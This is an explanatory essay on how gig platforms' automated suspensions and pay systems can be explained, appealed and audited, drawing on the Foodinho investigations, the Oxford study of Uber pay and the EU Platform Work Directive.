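
A customer's mistaken judgment does the most damage when a platform acts on it without telling the worker what happened. Suppose the reviewer had confirmed the late courier's suspension on Saturday at 09:20. The courier might have received this message:

> Your account has been suspended because your performance did not meet our standards. We made this decision after careful review. Please visit the Help Centre for more information.

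The courier can't answer this, because it doesn't identify the order, the score or the person who decided. A usable notice states the decision, the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, what would change the result, and how to reach someone with the power to change it:

> We suspended your account today, Saturday, at 09:20. You cannot accept orders or book shifts. Your score fell from 4.08 to 3.95 after a customer gave one star to an order that arrived 18 minutes late on Friday evening. You reached the restaurant at 19:15, but we have no record of when you received the food. We consider suspending couriers whose score is below 4.00, and customer ratings make up 33% of the score. Our software flagged your account, and Jan Peeters decided to suspend it. If the restaurant caused the delay, we will remove the rating, restore your score to 4.08 and reopen your account. You can tell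 us when you received the food by replying here or calling Ana Novak, who took no part in the decision and can reopen your account. A photo or a message from that evening would help, but you don't need one. If you contact her by noon on Sunday, she will answer before booking opens on Monday at 16:00. You can also object later.

The sentence about the missing handover time is the most useful. It shows the courier which fact to supply, and writing it would have made the reviewer notice the gap. A platform may hesitate to admit that its records are incomplete, but a courier who has to guess what went wrong will probably send a long message about the wrong thing.

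The statement of what would change the result also has to describe something the courier can do. About a dozen five-star ratings would lift the score back to 4.00 if nothing else changed. Saying so would explain the score correctly, but a suspended courier can't collect ratings.

If a platform identifies the order, the courier may remember who lives at the address and confront the customer. The platform can leave out the name and address, or wait and mention several orders together. Uber's delay on ratings partly allows the second option. But a suspended courier shouldn't have to wait a week for the reasons, and can't explain why a delivery was late without knowing which order it was. Warning couriers not to contact customers about ratings seems better than withholding the facts.

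The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has criticised a similar imbalance in online recruitment tests. Some employers see more detailed results than candidates do, and the authority considers it difficult, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they can't see. The late courier would have the same problem if the reviewer saw the order and the star rating but the courier saw only a lower average.

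### Trade secrets and fraud

The same authority drafted guidance on such explanations and invited comments until 26 May 2026. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the 31-page draft covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, from online car hire to loans. It would cover the late courier's suspension only if Peeters had approved it without meaningful review.

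Companies often object that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Amsterdam appeal court rejected this as a reason for Uber and Ola to withhold explanations altogether. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company believes some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

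The notice sent to the courier who was late reveals very little of commercial value. A competitor would learn the weight given to customer ratings and one threshold, but could not rebuild the platform's dispatch software from them. Couriers who know the weight might ask customers for five stars, which is annoying but not fraudulent.

Fraud prevention is a stronger reason for secrecy. If a platform announces that it flags drivers after three detours of more than two kilometres, a dishonest driver can take two and avoid being flagged. The platform can still describe the trip without disclosing the limit. For example, it could tell the driver that Tuesday afternoon's trip covered nine kilometres when the direct route was six, and that it suspects an attempt to raise the fare. An honest driver can then explain that a bridge on the direct route was closed.

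Telling a worker which fact led to a decision sometimes also reveals how the platform detects fraud. Suppose software suspends a courier because someone else's account had used the same phone. The courier may have bought the phone second-hand, but can only explain this after learning that the phone was the problem. A fraudster who learns the same thing will use a different phone next time. The platform should probably still disclose the fact before closing an account permanently, because otherwise the courier has no real chance to respond. Where disclosure would expose an ongoing investigation, someone independent could at least examine the whole file.

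### Where workers give up

Some workers may never challenge a decision because they don't know they can. A survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five respondents didn't know about their right to human intervention in important automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). The survey covered residents in general, rather than platform workers specifically. A courier who has just lost access to work has more reason to look up the rules, but may have less time or read Dutch poorly.

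Workers who do object often start with chat support. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers, mainly in the Delhi region and Bengaluru, and all of them mentioned it. Chat worked well for urgent problems during a job, such as cancelling an order. For penalties, missing pay and deactivations, workers complained of poor answers, missing reasons and no deadline. They wanted to call someone, which only some platforms allowed.

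The platform penalised one of these workers for not wearing the company T-shirt, although he had sent a selfie in it. His evidence was unusually good because the platform already had the photo, and an employee could have settled the case by looking at it.

Most workers have to find their own proof when they challenge a decision. The late courier's phone can show that he or she spent 18 minutes at the restaurant, but not whether the food was ready. A photo of the full counter or a message to a dispatcher would be better evidence, but few couriers collect any during an ordinary delay. The restaurant knows whether the food was ready, but may not want to admit that it was slow. The platform can ask the restaurant more easily than the courier can, and should do so before rejecting a challenge for lack of evidence.

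The next table uses the earlier example of an invented platform that suspended 1,000 workers in a month, about 80 of them wrongly. Fifty workers complained, and 20 got their accounts back. The share of workers who don't know their rights is roughly the Dutch survey's figure, and the other new figures are invented.

| Stage | Wrongly suspended workers left | Why others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 80 | – |
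| Know they can ask for a person | 48 | The notice didn't mention it |
| Send a challenge | 32 | They expected to lose or had found other work |
| Supply relevant evidence | 26 | They didn't know which facts the platform had used |
| Reach someone who reads it | 22 | A chatbot closed the case |
| **Get the account back** | **20** | The reviewer upheld a wrong decision |
| Receive their lost income | 5 | The platform reopened the account without paying |

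The other 18 complaints came from workers whom the platform had rightly suspended. The platform could report a generous-sounding 40% success rate for challenges, although only a quarter of the wrongly suspended workers got their accounts back.

Better reviewers would help only a little. If reviewers corrected every wrong decision that reached them, 22 workers would return instead of 20. If every notice explained how to reach a person, and the additional workers behaved like the others, about 33 would return. Challenges would also rise from 50 to about 83, because rightly suspended workers would read the same notice. Without more reviewers, the queue would grow.

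### Reopening the account and paying for lost work

When a worker successfully challenges a suspension, the platform should restore their score and place in the booking order as well as their account, and pay them for the work they lost because of the suspension.

Suppose a courier who earns €80 a day, four days a week, is suspended for two weeks and loses €640. If the best shifts have gone when the courier returns, and earnings fall to €60 a day for the next week, the total loss is €720. These figures are invented, but a platform has the past earnings and booking times to make a similar estimate. It could pay the estimated loss automatically when it reverses a suspension, because a worker who has just got an account back may not want to start another dispute with the company that assigns the work.

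Going to court makes little sense for the small sums involved. Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023 and found median earnings of $5.12 an hour after expenses and the value of missing benefits. At that rate, 40 hours of work are worth about $205, much less than a lawyer usually costs. Someone earning so little is also unlikely to have savings for a long appeal.

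### What surveys can establish about appeals

The Texas survey was part of a larger Human Rights Watch study of ride-hailing, shopping and food delivery platforms, which also included interviews with 95 workers in Texas and 12 other states. The organisation's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025) reports that workers could not fully understand how the platforms assigned jobs or calculated pay, which made these decisions extremely hard to challenge. Workers also feared that an app would fire them without explanation, according to JURIST's *Human rights group says major US digital labor platforms misclassifying gig workers*, a legal news report on the study.

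These findings are evidence of what can go wrong, but Human Rights Watch warns that its survey can't be generalised to other workers because its sample was not random. The larger surveys of drivers in California and New York have a similar weakness.

A reliable appeal rate would have to come from platform records covering everyone who lost access, since a survey of people who appealed misses those who never found the form. The platform would report how many challenged the decision, how many reached a person, how many got their accounts back and how many received compensation. It should also separate cases by cause. Otherwise, a driver who renews an expired licence after two days could count as a successful appeal and make the fraud reviews look better than they are.

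### When a process seems fair

Many studies ask workers whether they consider a process fair, which is easier to measure than whether the decision was right. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, examined perceived fairness outside platform work. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers. Many wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what proof there was, as a courier would.

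The researchers then gave 223 people a description of a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. Some read that a civil servant assessed each address the AI had flagged and decided whether to send a warning. Others read that the AI's assessment led directly to the warning. Participants considered the arrangement with a civil servant more competent, benevolent and honest.

Participants still didn't see it as kind. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its benevolence −0.49 on average, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. Benevolence had no significant link to fairness once the researchers accounted for competence and integrity. Fairness ratings were 0.42 points higher for each additional point for competence and 0.63 points higher for each additional point for integrity. If workers react similarly, a friendlier tone in rejection letters will do little to make a platform seem fair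 when its reviewers seem careless.

Earlier studies had mostly found no clear benefit from adding a person. Yurrita and colleagues suspect the person's role matters. Their civil servant made the final decision, while the people in most earlier studies only supervised the software. But their participants judged an imaginary case about someone else's home, and a warning letter is much less serious than losing an income. The case also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the civil servant would have sent fewer warnings to innocent people.

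Workers may also believe that people are in charge when they aren't. When Kumar and Narayanan asked who decided on orders and pay, workers named supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". Believing this did not help them reach a person about a penalty.

Another Indian study, *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, seems at first to support clear rules and good appeals. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel logistics. They estimated how much supportive practices, such as training and useful feedback, improved performance by making workers feel that they and the platform were committed to each other. The effect was 0.088 for workers under the least algorithmic control, 0.041 for those in the middle and 0.092 for those under the most.

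The researchers call the weak point the "murky middle". They argue that moderate control with unclear rules confuses workers, while strict control can work well if workers understand it and can get mistakes corrected. Their questionnaire measured how closely workers felt monitored and restricted. The researchers acknowledge that it did not measure whether the rules were clear or whether workers could appeal. The pattern fits their explanation, but also others, such as better training on the strictest platforms.

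Some workers prefer software to a human manager. American workers in *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management* (Enriquez and Anttila, 2025) described abusive managers and unstable schedules in earlier low-wage jobs, and some found the platform's rules more consistent. But those who felt more in control had not yet gone through a deactivation. Workers who needed to appeal often ran into stonewalling. A platform that surveys only its active workers could therefore report high satisfaction with an appeals process that few of them have used.

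Platforms could ask workers whether the process was fair after they have presented their case but before they learn the result. Once they know the result, their answer will tend to depend on whether they won, whatever the reviewer did.

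## How unions, authorities and researchers check a platform

A courier who loses points after a restaurant is slow to prepare an order can dispute that case, but finding out whether slow restaurants regularly lead to lost points requires examining many deliveries together. Suppose that 200 couriers give a union their records of 10,000 deliveries (all figures invented). The courier waited more than 15 minutes at the restaurant in 500 of these deliveries, and 40 of them (8%) received one star. Of the other 9,500 deliveries, 95 (1%) received one star. The average courier in this group had only two or three long waits, far too few to notice the pattern.

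Outsiders have four main ways of getting such data, and all of them depend on the platform to some extent.

| Route | What it covers | How long it takes | What the platform controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for workers' representatives | Every automated system, but mostly in general terms | Due before a system starts or changes; evaluation at least every two years | Writes the documents and runs the evaluation |
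| Inspection by an authority | Potentially every record | About 23 months from first inspection to order in both Foodinho cases | Explains its systems and answers follow-up questions |
| Disclosure ordered by a court | Data relevant to one dispute | More than two and a half years in the drivers' cases against Uber | Finds the data and hands it over |
| Data pooled by workers | Only workers who take part | Two years for an Oxford-led study of Uber | Chooses the fields in its reply to each worker |

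### Documents for workers' representatives

The European Union's Platform Work Directive entitles workers' representatives to more than a description of each system. Under Article 8, a platform must ask for their views when it assesses the risks to workers' personal data, and then give them the assessment. It must also send them information on the evaluation required every two years. Article 17 adds the number of people working through the platform and, on request, their average hours and income. A union could use these figures to see that average income fell after a new pay formula, but not whose income fell.

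Article 13 requires platforms to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change one. The representatives can bring an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. This right to an expert covers only consultation. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, Wray (2026) wants governments to extend it. A union could currently have an expert at the platform's expense when the platform plans a new score, but might have to find its own to interpret the evaluation two years later.

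None of these articles lets representatives log in to a dashboard. A union could try to negotiate for a read-only one, since Article 28 allows collective agreements to set more specific rules. Representatives would then see trends much sooner than in a report every two years, although the platform would still choose what to display.

### What inspectors found in Glovo's systems

Italy's data protection authority has twice investigated Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company. The first investigation began with an inspection in July 2019 and ended in June 2021 with a fine of €2.6 million. It involved about 19,000 riders, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021).

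Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists the company's violations. Foodinho had not told riders that software scored them and used the score to decide who booked shifts first. It also had no suitable way for riders to reach a person, give their side or contest a result. The authority ordered the company to provide one, to check regularly that its algorithms produced accurate results, and to prevent improper or discriminatory use of customer feedback. Foodinho had 60 days to make most of the changes, according to GRC World Forums, a compliance news service.

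The second investigation followed the death of the courier in Florence in October 2022. This time, the inspectors found several things they would not have learned from the company's documents.

Glovo's courier app exchanged a "rating" with the company's servers. Staff first said they did not know what it meant, but later explained that it was left over from an older version of the app and that every courier in Italy had received the same value, 4.5, since 2021. The rating apparently did no harm. But even an honest company can't describe a score to workers' representatives if it doesn't know about it.

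The inspectors also found two reasons for blocking or deactivating an account, "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments", that were not on the lists the company had provided. Foodinho said it did not use them in Italy, but Garante Privacy concluded from the data it had obtained that staff had used them.

Foodinho claimed that couriers could book shifts freely, but its own figures showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan were full every day, so couriers who booked late because of a low score lost opportunities to work. A labour court in Turin also found in March 2024 that the score led to fully automated decisions.

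Foodinho submitted an expert report as proof of human involvement. The report counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022 and argued that this was few enough for staff to have handled. The inspectors counted 6,369 for the whole year, which is almost 40% more per day, and the same staff also had to handle tens of thousands of blocks.

The authority then examined the database query behind the report. The query selected only deactivations linked to an employee's email address, so it could not have found any that the software carried out by itself. The report also used averages to show that people could have checked couriers' documents at the recorded speed, but the detailed data contained peaks well above what the experts themselves considered possible for a person.

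A union that received only the expert report could not have discovered any of this, so access to the query and the underlying records mattered more than access to the conclusions.

### The same order three years later

Foodinho says it removed the fixed rating in January 2024 and the two disputed reasons by the end of February, before the second investigation ended. In November 2024, the authority fined the company €5 million and banned it from processing riders' biometric data, which the company had used for facial recognition. QuotidianoPiù reports that the company had also tracked riders' locations after their working hours.

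Italy's privacy authority again found that Foodinho lacked adequate safeguards for workers subject to automated decisions. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that Foodinho must prevent improper and discriminatory uses of customer feedback, as the authority had already ordered in 2021.

That feedback may have come to count for more. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's analysis of the first order, puts customer ratings at 15% of the score, compared with 33% in Florence in 2023. This is only a hint that couriers became more dependent on customers' opinions, because the formula had also changed in other ways and the later weights varied between cities.

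Foodinho's appeal against the first order was still pending in December 2023. According to the Centro Diritti Umani, a human rights centre at the University of Padua, the company decided to pay a reduced fine and not contest the measures in the second order. It received an extra 90 days to comply because the changes were technically complex.

Most platforms can also expect fewer than two inspections in five years. Wray reports that labour inspectorates across Europe are often understaffed and cites an ILO recommendation of one inspector per 10,000 workers. Data protection authorities, which enforce most of the Directive's rules on algorithms, also need staff who can read a database query.

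### The Oxford study of Uber's pay

Workers can also collect the data themselves. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. The University of Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests drivers' personal data from platforms on their behalf.

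Uber's reply for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files. Drivers and organisers helped the researchers work out what the fields meant, and the researchers then combined the files. Fifteen drivers attended a session to help choose what to measure. They wanted to know how Uber split fares, how long they waited for jobs, and what had changed after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Until then, Uber took a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately.

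The choice of how to measure working time made a large difference. Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time spent waiting for a job.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition of working time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
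| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, measured by the tribunal's definition. Uber's median share of the fare rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half.

Uber had already responded to press reports that it took as much as 47% of some fares. A spokesman said that its share was not that high when averaged over a week and had been stable for years. The study partly supports him, because Uber's average share was still 25%.

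Drivers can receive a smaller share of total fares even when Uber's average percentage per trip stays the same. If Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare (10%) and £16 of a £40 fare (40%), its average per trip is 25%, but it has kept £17 of £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with Uber taking larger shares of higher fares. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38% from its level in 2020 to early 2022. Uber began showing drivers its weekly average share around the end of 2024, but they still cannot see its share of each trip.

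The researchers' conclusion that drivers' experience lost its value after dynamic pricing is less convincing. They trained models to predict pay and report that data from before dynamic pricing no longer predicted pay well afterwards. But a model trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 fairly well, while one trained on trips from 2022 failed completely. Something other than dynamic pricing may have distorted the data from the years in between.

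The study's 258 volunteers are a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in the UK, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to join. More drivers competing for the same passengers could also have lowered pay, so the researchers do not claim that dynamic pricing caused all the changes.

The researchers also depended on whatever data Uber sent. For about a year from February 2022, the field that had contained the passenger's fare held something else, which left no usable fares for the year just before dynamic pricing began. Uber's replies had no trip number, so they matched fares to payments by time.

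### Tools that workers run

The US project FairFare collects drivers' data to estimate Uber's share of fares. Binns and colleagues report that it influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. They also took inspiration from the Shipt Calculator, a tool with which workers on the American delivery platform Shipt pooled their pay records. The calculator showed that a new pay algorithm had affected workers unevenly.

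Pooled trip records are better suited to checking pay than suspensions. The 258 drivers in the Oxford study provided records of about 5,800 trips each, which gave the researchers many payments to compare. If 2% of drivers lose their accounts in a year, only about five drivers in a group that size would be suspended. Pooled records also cannot show which offers went to drivers outside the group, or why.

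Pooling records creates a privacy risk, since years of trips reveal where a driver lives and when the house is empty. In the Oxford project, staff first processed the files on a dedicated laptop at Worker Info Exchange's office. The researchers received the data without names or email addresses, and with driver numbers replaced by codes they could not trace to a person. A small union may struggle to protect records this well.

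### A two-yearly evaluation, step by step

The evaluation that Article 10 requires could avoid many of these gaps, because the platform has every worker's records. The Directive does not prescribe a method, so the steps below show one reasonable approach, using invented figures.

Evaluators first choose which decisions to examine. A platform might have made 10 million assignments and 6,000 suspensions in two years. A random sample of 1,000 of these decisions would more likely than not contain no suspensions. Suspensions, refused payments and large drops in score therefore need separate samples, as do workers who stopped getting offers.

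Next, the evaluators draw the samples. Wray reports that the European Commission's expert group suggested representative sampling. Workers' representatives should see the query that selects the cases, because a filter like the one in Foodinho's expert report could remove the decisions they are worried about. They can also compare totals. If 6,000 accounts lost access but the log contains 5,200 suspensions, the evaluators have to find the other 800 before sampling.

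They then reconstruct each sampled case from the log and, for some, ask the courier and the restaurant for evidence that the log lacks. If 40 of the 400 sampled suspensions turn out to be wrong, about 600 of all 6,000 suspensions probably were.

After comparing groups of workers, the evaluators test overrides. They can plant errors for reviewers to correct and check whether each correction reaches the score, the booking order and the worker's pay. They also need context to interpret the number of real overrides. Foodinho's expert counted 198 manual changes in one week, which the company presented as significant supervision. The authority considered this very few for a system that scored thousands of couriers, and noted that staff had only adjusted results the software had already produced.

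Finally, the platform has to change the system or stop using it if the results are bad enough. It should agree with the representatives beforehand which results would require this, since a manager who has already seen the results can find a reason to wait. It should also repeat the test after any important change. Otherwise, a faulty rule introduced a month after one evaluation could run for 23 months before the next.

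### Comparing suspension rates

Suppose that the evaluators want to know whether a platform suspends one group of workers more often than another. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 3%. If the rates are really equal, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of workers they need in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

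The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The two products measure how much the rates vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference. With only 400 workers per group, the chance of detecting the same difference falls to about 15%. A small platform that finds "no significant difference" may have too few workers to detect one.

In this invented comparison, each group has 4,000 workers:

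| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Day workers suspended | 48 of 3,200 (1.5%) | 24 of 1,600 (1.5%) |
| Night workers suspended | 32 of 800 (4%) | 96 of 2,400 (4%) |
| **All workers suspended** | **80 of 4,000 (2%)** | **120 of 4,000 (3%)** |

Group B's suspension rate is one percentage point higher overall, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 1.7, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the two groups have identical rates among people who work at the same time of day. Group B has more suspensions because more of its members work at night.

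This does not clear the platform. The evaluators still have to ask why night workers lose their accounts so often. The few kitchens open at night may be slow, for example. The evaluators also have to ask why group B works at night. If low scores pushed its members out of the evening shifts, the scoring system helped to create the difference, and comparing night workers only with each other would hide this effect.

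The evaluators should also recheck the 200 suspensions. If 8 of group A's 80 and 36 of group B's 120 were wrong, a member of group B would be 4.5 times as likely to be wrongly suspended as a member of group A, a much larger gap than the one between the overall suspension rates.

### When the platform may not infer ethnicity or health

Checking whether a platform treats groups of workers equally requires knowing who belongs to which group. Platforms often know workers' age and sex, but Article 7 of the Directive forbids them to use automated systems to infer ethnic origin, migration status, disability or state of health, among other things. A platform therefore can't have software guess ethnicity from names, even though Article 10 requires it to evaluate equal treatment. The ban protects workers from a company that might misuse such guesses, but it also makes some discrimination harder to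 detect.

Workers could voluntarily give information such as their ethnicity or health to a university or another independent body. The platform would supply the suspension data under coded worker numbers and receive only totals for large groups. This would need careful legal preparation, because EU law gives data on ethnicity and health special protection.

If one in five workers answers the survey, each group must also have about 19,000 members to yield 3,800 answers. The people who answer may not be typical either. Suppose the platform suspends 2% of each group, and the response rate is one in five except among suspended members of one group, who are angry and answer twice as often. That group's suspension rate would appear to be 3.9%, and the evaluators would report discrimination that did not exist.

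Evaluators can sometimes work without sensitive data about workers by examining a platform's rules. Foodinho's score, for example, counted shifts that a courier had booked but not started. An evaluator can ask how this would affect a courier who is taken to hospital just before a shift, without knowing anyone's medical history. Courts can also examine a system's effects. Nardocci (2021) writes that a court in Bologna found Deliveroo's shift-booking system discriminatory in December 2020, the first such decision by an Italian judge.

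### Seeing a problem without the power to stop it

The Foodinho cases only partly support the hope of some campaigners and officials that access for outsiders will make oversight effective. Inspectors exposed claims that nobody else could have checked, and the company removed some questionable features while they were still investigating. But three years after the first order, couriers still lacked adequate safeguards.

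Outsiders' powers also differ greatly. Researchers can publish their results but can't change a platform's pay formula. Under the Directive, platforms must consult representatives on important changes, but representatives can't veto them. Article 19 allows representatives to take part in legal proceedings on workers' behalf, and courts and authorities can then order a platform to act. All of these routes are likely to take too long to help a suspended courier pay the next rent.

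Wray says that companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse requests for data, which can cause further delay. Article 21 allows national courts to order the disclosure of confidential information and to protect it, for example by limiting who may read it. A union without a court case has to rely on what the platform is willing to explain, or ask an authority to investigate.

The union that pooled 10,000 deliveries can show the platform that couriers get eight times as many one-star ratings after long waits. Until the platform excludes those ratings, couriers will keep losing points when kitchens are slow, and each courier can only ask a reviewer to correct the latest case.
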